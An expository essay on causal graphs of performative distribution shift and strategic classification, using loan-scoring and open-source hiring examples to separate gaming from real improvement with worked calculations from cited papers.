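# Causal graphs of the distribution shift caused by deploying a model: which variables its decisions can move

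## How a causal graph represents a deployed model

A predictive model uses recorded facts to estimate something unknown, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Developers fit the model to past cases and usually assume that future cases will follow the same probability distribution. Researchers call a change in this distribution a distribution shift, and it often makes the model less accurate. Some shifts have causes unrelated to the model, such as an aging population. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) call these shifts exogenous, and they call shifts endogenous if they result from decisions people make with the model's help. A causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, helps identify which parts of the data an endogenous shift can affect.

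### A bank puts a credit score to use

Suppose a bank trains a model on its old loans. For each borrower, the bank has features X, such as income, card balance and payment history, and an outcome Y, whether the borrower defaulted. The bank then deploys the model, using its scores to help decide who gets a loan and at what price.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) separates two reasons why the data change after the bank deploys its model. Applicants with a high predicted risk may get a higher interest rate, and the heavier payments make default more likely. Applicants may also change their finances or payment patterns to lower their predicted risk. Either way, next year's loans differ from the ones the bank used to train the model.

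*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) describes this situation in general terms. Prediction is performative when deploying the model changes the distribution on which its users will judge it. Let θ be the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns features into a score. The distribution map takes θ to D(θ), the joint distribution of features and outcomes that results from making decisions with that model. Ordinary supervised learning is the special case in which D(θ) is the same for every θ. In the general case, a developer should judge a model by its average loss on its own D(θ).

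The map is very general, and it pays for this by leaving out the mechanism. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, note that it "does not posit any specific mechanism for the distribution shift". An invented example shows how much that omits. Suppose 100 people apply before deployment and the same 100 after it:

| | Low card balance | High card balance |
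|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | 50 applicants, 5 defaults | 50 applicants, 20 defaults |
| After deployment | 70 applicants, 13 defaults | 30 applicants, 12 defaults |

Two different histories could produce the same counts. In the first, 20 people with high balances, 8 of them future defaulters, moved their debt where the bank could not see it just before applying, and nothing else changed. The bank should then stop relying on card balances. In the second, those 20 people paid off their debt for good, so only 2 of them defaulted, but the larger loans that the bank now offers to low-balance customers pushed 6 other people into default. The bank should then keep rewarding repayment but lend smaller sums. D(θ) shows that the joint distribution changed, but not which variable moved or why.

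### Arrows, interventions and paths

A causal graph summarises a set of structural equations. In *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014), every variable in the model has an equation that computes its value from its direct causes and from background factors outside the model. An arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. The smallest useful graph, income → default, represents the equation Y = f(X, U), where X is income, Y is default and U is everything else that affects default.

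The strong assumptions in a causal graph are in the arrows it leaves out. Drawing the chain schooling → income → default without a direct arrow from schooling to default means assuming that schooling doesn't affect default when income and the background factors are held fixed.

Some variables affect the data, but the system never records them. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) draws measured variables as solid circles and unmeasured ones as hollow circles. For the bank, an unmeasured variable H might be how carefully a person manages money.

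An intervention, written do(X = x), sets the variable X from outside by replacing its equation with the constant x and leaving every other equation unchanged. On the graph, this removes all arrows into X. In the two-node graph default → collection letter, letters predict defaults extremely well, but a bank that stopped sending them would have just as many defaults, because the intervention removes the only arrow between the two.

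Two variables can also move together without either affecting the other. In the graph phone bills ← H → default, H is how careful a person is. Careful people tend to pay their phone bills on time and repay their loans, so the two variables are correlated. H is called a confounder because it is a common cause of both. Among equally careful people, phone bills would no longer help to predict default.

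A variable with two arrows pointing into it on a path is a collider, and it behaves in the opposite way to a common cause. Its causes can be independent until someone conditions on it, meaning that they look only at cases where it takes a certain value. Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate this with two independent coin tosses and a witness who reports at least one tail. Given the report, the second coin is a tail with probability 2/3. If the first coin turns out to be heads, the second must be tails, so learning one result now changes the probability of the other. The same happens at a bank that approves anyone with either a high income or a guarantor. Among its approved customers, those without a guarantor all have high incomes, even if income and having a guarantor are unrelated among all applicants.

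A graphical test called d-separation combines these cases. A set of variables S blocks a path if the path contains a variable in S that is not a collider on it, or a collider that lies outside S and has no descendant in S. A variable's descendants are those that can be reached from it by following arrows forwards. If S blocks every path between two variables, then S d-separates them, and they are independent given S in every distribution that the graph allows. Income d-separates schooling from default in the chain above, and H d-separates phone bills from default.

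### The deployment node

A causal graph of the bank's model includes each applicant's variables twice. X and Y are the features and outcome as they would have been without the model, and X′ and Y′ are the features and outcome after people and the bank have responded. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a large family of distribution maps this way, as a base case plus a transformation that depends on θ. Including the variables twice also avoids the cycle that could arise because features determine a score and the score may change the features. D-separation, in the form given here, needs a graph without cycles.

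The graph also needs a deployment node, M, which many authors draw as a square. M = 0 means that no model is in use, so X′ = X and Y′ = Y. M = θ means that the bank uses the model with parameters θ. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) uses two square nodes instead, one for whether a system is in use and one for its parameters. No arrow points into M, because the applicants the model will assess don't influence the bank's choice of model, though earlier applicants may. D(θ) is then the distribution of X′ and Y′ under do(M = θ). Perdomo and colleagues mention this interpretation, as an intervention "in some underlying causal graph", but don't draw the graph.

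The descendant rule is that deployment can change only the descendants of M. Every path out of M begins with an arrow pointing away from it, so a path to a non-descendant must contain a collider, where two arrows meet head to head, and the collider blocks the path. Deployment therefore cannot change an applicant's date of birth or a school record from ten years ago. However, the rule applies to the whole population of applicants. If the bank keeps data only on people to whom it lent, it conditions on its own decision, which is a descendant of M, and the mix of ages in its files can change even though nobody's age did.

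The deployment-node test checks whether using the model can change the relation it has learned, P(Y | X), the probability of each outcome given the features. If X′ d-separates M from Y′, then P(Y′ | X′) is the same with or without the model in use, and what the bank learned from its old loans still holds. An open path allows P(Y | X) to change, but the change may be tiny, or two effects may cancel.

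The test comes from selection diagrams, which Pearl and Bareinboim developed to determine when a finding from one population carries over to another. A selection diagram is a causal graph with extra square nodes, each pointing at a variable whose equation or background factors might differ between the two populations. If no square node points at a variable, the analyst assumes that its mechanism is the same in both.

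The placement of the square node can determine whether a result applies to a new population. In one of their examples, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to apply the result in New York, where people's language proficiency differs. Proficiency has no effect on the treatment or its outcome, but it is correlated with age, which was not measured. If proficiency differs only because New Yorkers acquire the language younger, the average effect carries over unchanged, but if it differs because New Yorkers are older, the effect may not carry over. No amount of data on treatment, outcome and proficiency can distinguish these cases, so the analyst must use outside knowledge to decide where the square node points. The analyst also needs outside knowledge to distinguish the two histories that could have produced the bank's table.

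The deployment node is a selection node whose two populations are the same applicants with and without the model. *External Validity* deals mostly with causal effects, but Pearl and Bareinboim had also covered purely statistical relations in a 2011 paper. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) describes a classifier as the typical case. In *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018) based their method for predictive models on the 2011 paper. By their definition, a set of features Z supports a stable prediction of a target T if P(T | Z) = P(T | Z, S), where S is the selection node.

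### Four places where deployment can act

The older machine learning names for shifts depend on which part of the joint distribution changes. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the current definitions. In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. In label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X | Y), the distribution of features for each outcome, stays the same. Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X). Butler and colleagues use that name only when P(X) stays the same, but Fybish and Susnjak use it for any change in the relation between features and outcome, which is more convenient here.

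Butler and colleagues point out that names such as "covariate shift" are "agnostic to causal structure". They imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. The inputs have a different distribution there, so the staff reweight the training data, the standard correction for covariate shift, but this barely helps. The two hospitals use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient, so the right remedy is calibration.

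The deployment node also lets us reason in the other direction, from an assumption about the mechanism to the shifts it permits. Four small graphs cover the basic cases. The table omits the original X and Y where the result doesn't depend on them.

| Deployment acts on | Graph | Cannot change | Shift permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| a cause of the outcome | M → X′ → Y′ | P(Y given X) | covariate |
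| a non-causal feature | M → X′ ← X ← H → Y′ | P(Y) | concept, with a change in P(X) |
| the outcome directly | M → Y′ ← X′ | P(X) | concept |
| the outcome, which then changes the features | M → Y′ → X′ | P(X given Y) | label |

**A cause of the outcome.** Suppose the model penalises debt, applicants pay some of theirs off, and lower debt makes default less likely. Fewer people now have high debts and fewer default, so both P(X) and P(Y) change. But conditioning on X′ blocks the only path from M to Y′, so people with a given level of debt default as often as before. This case is benign for the bank, and it rests on the strong assumption that debt and default share no unobserved cause. If carefulness (H) affects both, the graph also contains the path M → X′ ← X ← H → Y′. X′ is a collider on that path, so conditioning on it opens the path, and the default rate at a given level of debt can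 change.

Phone bill payment is a non-causal feature that predicts default only because careful people pay their bills. Once applicants learn that the model rewards a clean phone record, some of the careless ones set up automatic payments. This is gaming, a change that alters the prediction but not the true outcome. M has no directed path to Y′, so the overall default rate does not change. But a clean record becomes a weaker sign of carefulness, since some applicants now have one only because of automatic payments.

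Subbaswamy and colleagues work through a medical case with the same structure. A model diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Smoking, which the data do not record, raises the risk of cancer and also leads doctors to prescribe aspirin, under policies that vary between hospitals. Conditioning on aspirin opens the path from cancer through smoking to the prescription policy. So does conditioning on chest pain, since aspirin relieves it. The only stable set of features is the empty one, which leaves the developer predicting the base rate of cancer for everybody. (They go on to propose an estimator that does better, by treating aspirin use as if an intervention had set it.)

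**A model's decisions can affect the outcome directly.** Suppose the applicants' features stay the same, but the bank charges high-risk applicants more. P(X) cannot change, but P(Y | X) can, because conditioning on any set of features will not block a direct arrow from M to Y′. Researchers call this special case outcome performativity. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner draw the arrow in more detail, as a path from the features through the prediction to the outcome. Kehrenberg and colleagues give an example with a beneficial effect, in which schools use a model to find pupils at risk of not graduating and then help them. The pupils' past grades are fixed, but their chances of graduating improve.

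Conditioning on the interest rate as well as the features is a partial remedy. It blocks the path in the graph from the model to default if the model affects default only through the rate, the bank records the rate, and nothing unrecorded affects both the rate and default. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest conditioning on the rate for the loan example. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) takes a related approach, in which developers need a record of the deployed model's predictions to foresee how a new model will change P(Y | X).

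A model's decisions can change the outcome, which then changes the features. Suppose the outcome is financial distress and the features are its symptoms, such as overdrafts. Higher interest rates push more people into distress, which leads to more overdrafts. Distress still produces symptoms at the same rate, so P(X | Y) is unchanged and the result is label shift. The model's predictions still go wrong. Say 80% of people in distress have an overdraft, compared with 10% of everyone else. If 10% of customers are in distress, then 47% of customers with an overdraft are in distress. If deployment doubles the share of customers in distress to 20%, that figure rises to 67%.

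The interest rate does the same harm in the last two cases, but the name of the shift depends on the direction of the arrow between features and outcome. This explains an apparent disagreement in the literature. Fybish and Susnjak describe the self-fulfilling loan score and classify changes to the outcome as concept shift, while *Learning the Distribution Map in Reverse Causal Performative Prediction* (2024), which assumes that outcomes cause features, classifies the same self-fulfilling prophecy as label shift. That paper also describes borrowers who manipulate their profiles as causing a class-conditional shift, a change in P(X | Y). This is the gaming case conditioned on the outcome, and the phone-bill graph permits it too.

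A real bank probably triggers several of these mechanisms at once. If M points at both X′ and Y′, both P(X) and P(Y | X) can change. Butler and colleagues think such joint shifts are more common than not in healthcare.

### Size and motive

An arrow stands for a possible effect of any size. As Pearl and Bareinboim stress, a graph without its equations is compatible with many distributions. A toy example from Perdomo and colleagues illustrates how much these distributions can differ. A feature X is either −1 or 1, the outcome Y equals 1 with probability ½ + μX + εθX, and the model predicts ½ + θX. Here ε measures how strongly the model affects the outcome. The graph is the same for every nonzero ε, with deployment acting directly on the outcome.

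The best model changes with ε. With μ = 0.2 and squared loss, the best choice is θ = 0.2 when ε = 0. In general, the model with the smallest loss on the distribution it brings about has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.25 when ε = 0.1 and 0.4 when ε = 0.25. Retraining until the model stops changing instead gives θ = μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.22 and 0.27 for the same values of ε. A developer who has only the graph knows that P(Y | X) may change but can't tell whether the change matters. Butler and colleagues note that when a shift is weak, many different strategies work about equally well.

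A causal graph also doesn't show why people change their features. Strategic classification, the study of people who change their features at a cost to get a better decision, models those reasons separately. Each person picks the new features x′ that maximise the benefit of the resulting decision minus the cost of moving from x to x′. Kehrenberg and colleagues observe that some features, like date of birth, have an effectively infinite cost, and that earning a little more may be feasible where earning a lot more is not. Even when a change is easy, people must know that it would help, and banks seldom publish their models. Applicants may take years to work out what raises a new score, whereas drivers leaving a concert can crowd a recommended side road the same evening.

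## Job applicants and open-source work: gaming or improvement

A software company gets more applications than its engineers can read, so it filters them with a classifier. One of the classifier's features is the code a candidate has contributed to open-source projects. Some applicants notice this and start contributing more. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) use this case to ask when contributing more makes people better engineers and when it only makes them look better.

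There is good evidence that developers do more open-source work when they are looking for a job. In *Career Concerns As Public Good*, Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck (2024) studied about 22,900 users of the code-sharing platform GitHub who had moved to a new place, about a third of whom changed jobs at the same time. While searching, these job changers were about 12% more active in open source than people who moved for other reasons. The extra work was mainly in programming languages that employers pay well for, and other users bookmarked and copied the resulting projects less than usual. This suggests that many of these developers were probably trying to appeal to recruiters, though they may still have learned something from the work.

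### Two graphs that fit the same records

Suppose the company has assessed the skill of 100 engineers. Of the 40 who had contributed to open source, 30 are skilled, compared with 15 of the 60 who had not.

The graph skill → contributions fits these records. In it, 45 out of 100 people become skilled for reasons other than contributing. Two thirds of them contribute, compared with 10 of the 55 others. The graph contributions → skill also fits. In that graph, 40 out of 100 people contribute, and three quarters of them become skilled, compared with a quarter of everyone else. Both graphs give the same counts because any joint distribution of two variables equals both P(X)P(Y | X) and P(Y)P(X | Y), so an analyst can always draw the arrow from either variable.

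Now suppose the classifier rewards contributions so strongly that all 100 people contribute. If contributions build skill, and the two have no common cause, 75 people end up skilled. If skill causes contributions, only 45 people are skilled, as before, and the company can no longer use contributions to identify them. Deployment affects contributions in both graphs, but skill is a descendant of the deployment node M only if contributions build it.

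More data of the same sort may not help. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014) shows that the ambiguity also arises for continuous variables with a linear relation and normally distributed noise. In many other cases, the data do contain evidence of the direction. If the effect is a nonlinear function of its cause plus independent noise, an equation of the same form usually won't fit in the reverse direction. Mooij and colleagues tested methods that use such evidence on 100 real pairs of variables, such as the altitude and temperature of weather stations. One of the best methods found the right direction 63% of the time, plus or minus 10 percentage points. The theory behind these methods also assumes that there are no common causes, feedback or selection effects, which an employer shouldn't rely on.

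Open-source maintainers, who review proposed changes and decide what goes into a project, know something about the arrow that the company's records don't contain. Lamb (2026), a maintainer, writes in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* that contributing used to help students and hobbyists learn the craft, because experienced maintainers commented on their code. Lamb now considers open source "much less valuable" for this, partly because AI tools are such good teachers. Lamb also reports that many newcomers submit large AI-generated changes and answer review comments within minutes with what looks like unedited AI text, and doubts that they learn much from these exchanges.

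If Lamb is right, the arrow from contributions to skill was real but has weakened. The opposite arrow was probably real too, since people need some skill to contribute. A graph without cycles can include both arrows if it has separate nodes for a person's skill before and after contributing.

### Strategic classification with fixed outcomes

The standard theory of strategic classification began with a simpler problem, in which people can change their features but not the outcome. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that knows children from homes with many books tend to do well. If the school selected pupils by the number of books at home, parents could fill the attic with books that nobody reads.

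They model this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier f, which outputs 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. Contestant has features x and can change them to y at a cost c(x, y). Contestant's best response is

Δ(x) = the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y).

Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2 to Contestant, so Contestant changes its features only if the change costs less than 2. Jury's payoff is the probability that f(Δ(x)) = h(x), where x is the original features, Δ(x) is the new features, and h is the true classification. Because h is applied to the original features, Contestant's changes cannot affect the true classification.

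When outcomes are fixed, Jury's natural response is to raise the bar. Suppose that the school wants children whose families originally owned at least 50 books, and that each extra book costs 0.1. A family will buy up to 19 books to get its child in, but not 20. If the school requires 69 books, it admits exactly the children it wants, but families that started with 50 to 68 books have to buy more just to show that they already qualified. Hardt and colleagues prove that Jury can efficiently find a nearly optimal classifier for a broad class of cost functions, including those in which each state has a cost that doesn't depend on how a person reached it. For cost functions in general, even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method.

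Podimata's (2025) survey, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, notes that work in this tradition treats every adaptation as gaming and tries to suppress it. This can be a mistake, because if contributing to open source teaches people to program, a company that raises its hiring threshold to offset the extra contributions will reject people who have become good enough to hire.

Miller and colleagues interpret h in this earlier work as the strongest possible causal model, in which a person's features completely determine the outcome. That is hard to reconcile with the original game, because if h were a causal equation, buying books would make a child do better at school, yet Hardt and colleagues compute h from the books the family owned before buying more. It seems more natural to treat h(x) as a fixed fact about the child that the original features happen to reveal.

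### Measuring improvement

Legal scholars had already drawn the distinction between gaming and improvement that the standard model lacks. *The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) gives the example of a program that judges people's health from their food purchases and fitness trackers. Someone who buys carrots without eating them and straps the tracker to a dog is gaming the program, but someone who starts to exercise and eat well is not, even if their only motive was a better score.

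Miller and colleagues express this distinction in causal terms, treating an adaptation as an intervention on a person's own features. A person with features x chooses the change a that maximises f(x + a) − c(a; x), where c(a; x) is the cost of that change. The new features are Δ(x) = x + a. In the notation of the deployment graph, the features become X′ = Δ(X) and the outcome becomes Y′. The improvement that a classifier causes is then

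I(f) = E[Y′] − E[Y],

the average outcome after people adapt minus the average outcome before. If I(f) is positive, the classifier incentivises improvement. If not, Miller and colleagues say that it incentivises gaming. For the 100 engineers, with Y = 1 for skilled and 0 for unskilled, I(f) is 0.3 if contributions build skill and 0 if skill causes contributions.

This is a crude way to label a classifier. A rule that everybody ignores has I(f) = 0 and so incentivises gaming by this definition, as does a rule that makes people worse. A positive average can also hide some people whose outcome got worse. Miller and colleagues therefore define improvement for people with particular original features as well:

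I(f; x) = E[Y′ | X = x] − E[Y | X = x].

Here Y′ is the counterfactual outcome that a person would have after adapting, given that their features were originally x. The original features matter because people decide what to change based on them, and because those features are also evidence about things the company can't observe.

Miller and colleagues' Example 3.1 can illustrate the second reason. Let X be how much a candidate has studied, Y their skill and Z their contributions, with

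Y = X + U_Y and Z = Y + U_Z.

X, U_Y and U_Z are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. U_Y might be talent, and U_Z might be a person's free time for unpaid work. Suppose a candidate starts with X = 0 and Z = 2 and moves to X = 0.5 and Z = 3.25.

An analyst could estimate this candidate's new skill in three ways. The first is to take the average skill of people in the old data with X = 0.5 and Z = 3.25, which is 1.875. This is too high, because it treats the new contributions as evidence of skill when the candidate made them to please a classifier. The second is to set X to 0.5 and Z to 3.25 for a random member of the population, which gives an average skill of 0.5. This is too low, because it leaves out the evidence from the candidate's earlier contributions. The third is a counterfactual calculation, which uses the original features to estimate the background factors. Z − X was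 originally 2, so talent and free time add up to 2, and each averages 1. Expected skill was therefore 0 + 1 = 1 before the change and is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 after it, an improvement of 0.5.

### A rule that rewards only contributions

The candidate's move is the best response to a classifier that ignores study and scores people by their contributions alone, f(z) = z. Contributions are a non-causal feature in this graph, since they result from skill and don't affect it. The classifier can still cause improvement as well as gaming.

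The result depends on what the changes cost. Miller and colleagues use a cost of ½aᵀCa, where a lists the changes in X and Z, and C is a 2 × 2 matrix. With C = [[1.25, −0.5], [−0.5, 1]], the cost of raising X by p and Z by q is

0.625p² − 0.5pq + 0.5q².

The middle term is negative, so the cost of raising both together is less than the sum of the costs of raising each alone, perhaps because people who have studied find it easier to write code that a project will accept. A candidate maximises q minus this cost. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives p = 0.4q, and doing the same for q gives q − 0.5p = 1. The solution is p = 0.5 and q = 1.25. Skill equals study plus a fixed amount of talent, so it rises by 0.5 for everyone, and I(f) = 0.5.

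Study doesn't affect the score directly, but it is still worth doing. Without extra study, the candidate does best by raising Z by 1, for a net benefit of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Changing both study and Z raises the net benefit to 1.25 − 0.625 = 0.625.

If the off-diagonal entry of C changes and everything else stays the same, the same classifier has very different effects:

| Off-diagonal entry of C | Change in study (X) | Change in contributions (Z) | Change in skill (Y) |
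|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +1.25 | +0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | +1.25 | −0.5 |

In the last row, contributing makes studying harder, perhaps because both use the same free time. People then study less to contribute more, and the company's applicants end up less skilled than if it had never used the classifier.

The causal graph is the same in every row. In the graph, skill can change only if study changes, and the costs determine whether study changes. The classifier uses only Z, but people adjust X in response to it, so the deployment node M needs arrows to both X′ and Z′. If M had arrows only to the features the classifier uses, the graph would wrongly imply that deployment can't affect skill.

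A single response can also combine gaming and improvement. In the first row, the extra 0.5 of skill accounts for 0.5 of the increase in contributions, and the other 0.75 is gaming. A positive I(f) means that people became more skilled on average, but their new scores may still overstate their skill.

AI coding tools have changed how much effort a contribution takes. In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, the open-source maintainer Neil (2026) describes how someone can ask an AI model to list interesting projects, find problems in them and submit fixes without ever having used the software. Neil suspects that a substantial share of recent contributions comes from people doing this to improve their profiles. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Vanderose (2026) counted proposed code changes that maintainers had flagged as low-quality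 AI output. The number rose in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026, and projects rarely accepted these changes. The count is rough, since some maintainers flagged a change only because it looked AI-generated, and it doesn't show how many of the contributors were looking for a job.

In the example, making contributions easier wouldn't by itself stop people from studying. If the entry of C for contributions alone falls from 1 to 0.5, candidates increase their study by 1.33 instead of 0.5, because they contribute more and study still makes contributing easier. The danger to improvement is that study might stop having this effect. If an AI tool can write an acceptable contribution as easily for a novice as for an expert, the off-diagonal entry is 0, and people contribute more without learning anything.

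### What a designer of improving rules must know

Miller and colleagues also prove a general result about designing such rules. In what they call the good incentives problem, one is given the joint distribution of features and outcome, together with a cost function, and must find a classifier with I(f) > 0 or correctly report that none exists. Their Theorem 4.1 concerns a causal graph with bounded variables, where it is known which variables are directly connected but not which way the arrows point. Under one further assumption, a solver that always answers the good incentives problem correctly can be used to find the direction of every arrow, with one call per edge.

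The proof takes one edge at a time. For an edge between A and B, it treats B as the outcome and the other variables as features, with a cost function chosen to be zero for changing A and too high for changing any other feature to be worthwhile.

The solver's answer gives the direction of the arrow between A and B. If the arrow runs from B to A, then A can't be an ancestor of B, because that would create a cycle. Changing A therefore can't affect B, so the solver must report that no improving classifier exists. If the arrow runs from A to B, some change in A raises the average of B. A classifier that accepts exactly the people who make that change is an improving classifier, so the solver can't report failure. The right change may depend on a person's starting value of A, so the proof adds a copy of A that keeps the old value for the classifier to use.

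The records of the 100 engineers and the costs are compatible with both graphs, but the correct answer to the good incentives problem is a classifier if contributions build skill and a report of failure if skill causes contributions. So no method that uses only the records and the costs can be right in both cases. A correct method also needs information from an experiment or from knowledge of how people learn to program.

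The further assumption is that for every arrow V → W, there is some way to set V, possibly depending on the other variables, that raises the average of W. Miller and colleagues prove that this holds for additive noise models, where each variable is a function of its direct causes plus independent noise, as long as the data contain no independences beyond those that d-separation implies. It can fail in other models, and their counterexample is Y = εX, where ε is independent of X and has mean zero. In a fair bet, for example, X is the stake, ε is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and Y is the result. A larger stake makes the result more variable, so X affects Y, but the average result is zero for any stake. The solver would therefore report failure even though the arrow runs from X to Y.

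A similar result applies to cost functions. Several papers on strategic classification assume what Miller and colleagues call an outcome-monotonic cost. Under this assumption, a change has zero cost if it doesn't raise the person's expected outcome, and otherwise its cost grows with the size of the increase. To write down such a function for job applicants, an analyst must already know whether contributing makes people more skilled. If it doesn't, extra contributions must have zero cost. Miller and colleagues prove that a procedure that can always construct these cost functions from data can also be used to orient every edge in the graph, again with one call per edge. In a linear example with n causal and m non-causal features, evaluating a single such function at 2(n + m) points is enough to identify the causal features and the sign of each one's effect.

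*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) lets outcomes change without asking anyone to sort features into causal and non-causal ones, but only by assuming that P(Y | X), as estimated from the old data, remains valid when people change their features. With a single feature, the best bar under this assumption is at least as high as the best bar if nobody adapted, and no higher than the best bar if people adapted but outcomes stayed fixed.

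But the assumption is itself a causal claim of the kind that a causal graph would represent. For the company's engineers, it implies that 75 out of 100 will be skilled once everyone contributes, which is correct if contributions build skill and far too high if skill causes contributions. Shrivastava and colleagues say that their approach is best justified where features are substantive credentials or investments in skill and not "mere signals". To judge whether open-source contributions meet that condition, the company needs to know whether they build skill, and the method was supposed to make such causal knowledge unnecessary.

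Podimata's survey describes designing rules that encourage improvement as "equivalent to identifying the causal model", but Theorem 4.1 proves only one direction of that equivalence. A solver for the good incentives problem would reveal the arrows in the causal graph. Knowing the arrows wouldn't be enough to solve the problem, because the designer would also need to know how large the effects are and how hard each change is for people. The theorem also requires a solver that works for every cost function, including the artificial ones in the proof. A company that wants one good rule for one group of applicants needs to know much less, and might find one by luck.

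Miller and colleagues stress that these are "not hardness results per se". Causal modelling faces the usual limits on what can be learned from observational data, but they see no further computational or statistical barrier. A company could pay a random half of its trainees to contribute to open source and test everyone's skill a year later. It could also compare applicants before and after a change in its own hiring rule, though this takes more care. The theorem's graphs also leave out hidden common causes. If talent leads people both to contribute and to become skilled, finding the direction of an arrow isn't enough to explain the correlation.

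### Who decides what counts as gaming

The word "gaming" usually implies disapproval. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the labels "gaming" and "improvement" often reflect a moral judgement, generally from the perspective of whoever operates the system. Bambauer and Zarsky try to use "gaming" neutrally and point out that almost everyone games something. Students take crash courses for admission tests, and people who want a mortgage use credit cards they don't need in order to build up a payment history. Bambauer and Zarsky expect observers to call such behaviour cheating more often when people of low status do it, and shrewd when people of high status do.

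Gaming can also benefit the people who do it. Bambauer and Zarsky argue that it gives them some control over how others judge them, although it often makes those judgements less accurate. In *The right to game AI-systems*, van den Boom proposes a right to game AI systems in areas such as insurance, health and welfare, as a legitimate way to resist and contest their decisions.

Once someone has chosen the outcome Y, whether a rule raises it is a factual question, so this objection doesn't affect the mathematics. But the choice of Y is not neutral, and in the hiring example the company makes it. The company cares about its applicants' skill, so I(f) leaves out how their contributions affect everyone else. Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck estimate that job seekers' efforts to impress employers account for 4.9% of all open-source activity, if developers change jobs every three years on average. They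 conclude that this work is less useful to other people than ordinary contributions but still has some value. The changes that maintainers flag as AI slop take up reviewers' time and mostly get rejected. If neither kind of work makes the contributor more skilled, I(f) is zero for both.

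## Causal, non-causal and hidden variables: which distributions shift

Even if a hiring rule makes people better engineers, the company's classifier may become less accurate. Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, study how accurate a classifier is after people have responded to it, when their responses can change the outcome. They argue that earlier work on improvement confuses the fact that outcomes can change with the wish that they change for the better. A change in either direction can reduce accuracy. If the classifier predicts that a candidate will fail, and the candidate then learns enough to succeed, the prediction is wrong.

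Accuracy and improvement can also conflict. In one of their examples, the rule that improves the most people also accepts many who adapt and still fail, while another rule makes no mistakes but improves nobody.

### One graph and three views of it

Horowitz and Rosenfeld divide the causes of the outcome Y into causal features X_c, which the system records, and an unobserved part U. The outcome is Y = h\*(X_c, U), where h\* may be partly random. The remaining features, X_r, are non-causal but correlated with U. For a software company, X_c might be the courses a person has taken, U their persistence, and X_r their record of open-source contributions, assuming that contributing teaches them nothing.

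The system and its users each observe only part of this graph. In the table, a dotted line means a correlation whose source the graph does not specify. For example, U might cause X_r, or the two might share a cause.

| View | Graph |
|---|---|
| True graph | X_c → Y ← U ⋯ X_r |
| The system's view | X_c → Y ⋯ X_r |
| The users' view | X_c → Ŷ ← X_r |

The system has no record of U, but U links X_r to Y in the old data, so a classifier can use X_r to predict the variation in Y that X_c doesn't explain. The users care about the prediction Ŷ, which depends on both X_c and X_r.

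After people respond, the features are X′_c and X′_r and the outcome is Y′ = h\*(X′_c, U). The developer wants the classifier f that minimises the probability that f(X′) differs from Y′. U is assumed to keep its old value, because it isn't an input to the classifier and so people have no direct reason to change it. This assumption can fail. In the cost example from Miller and colleagues, candidates studied more even though the classifier ignored study.

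### A certificate that teaches nothing

An invented data set illustrates what the graph implies. Out of 100 applicants, 50 hold a programming certificate (x = 1), and 80% of them succeed as programmers. The other 50 don't hold one (x = 0), and 30% of them succeed. The company starts accepting certificate holders and rejecting everyone else, and 20 people without a certificate then get one. These 20 live near a test centre, which is unrelated to how good they are at the job. All 100 applicants find programming work somewhere, so everyone's outcome is known.

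If the certificate only tests what people already know, it is a non-causal feature. Horowitz and Rosenfeld's Lemma 1 covers classifiers that use only such features. The new share of people at each x′ is the share who moved there plus the share who stayed. The new success rate is

P(Y | X′ = x′) = Σ_x P(X = x | X′ = x′) · P(Y | X = x).

This is an average of the old success rates, weighted by the share of people now at x′ who started at each value of X. Among the 70 certificate holders, 50 succeed at the old rate of 80% and 20 at the old rate of 30%. That gives 46 successes, a rate of about 0.66. Nobody's outcome has changed, so the overall success rate is still 0.55, but both P(X) and P(Y | X) have shifted.

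The graph, M → X′ ← X ⋯ U → Y, has the same structure as the phone-bill example, so conditioning on the collider X′ opens the path from the deployment node M to Y. Conditioning on X as well would close the path, but the company sees only X′.

A developer who knows the old distribution and how people respond can calculate the new rates without new data. Horowitz and Rosenfeld point out that this knowledge is enough to construct the best possible classifier. But uncertainty about individuals remains, because the company can't use the certificate to tell the 50 original holders from the 20 new ones, however many new records it collects.

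### A certificate that teaches people to program

Now suppose that people must take a course to get the certificate, and that the course accounts for the whole difference in success. U is independent of who had taken the course. The 20 newcomers then succeed 80% of the time, like the original holders. The success rate among holders stays at 0.80 (56 of 70), and the overall rate rises to 0.65.

This is Lemma 2. For a classifier that uses only causal features, with X_c independent of U,

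P(Y′ = y | X′_c = x) = Σ_u P(u) · P(Y = y | X_c = x, U = u) = P(Y = y | X_c = x).

People arrive at x with the same mix of U as those already there, so the old success rate still applies. Only P(X) changes, which is covariate shift.

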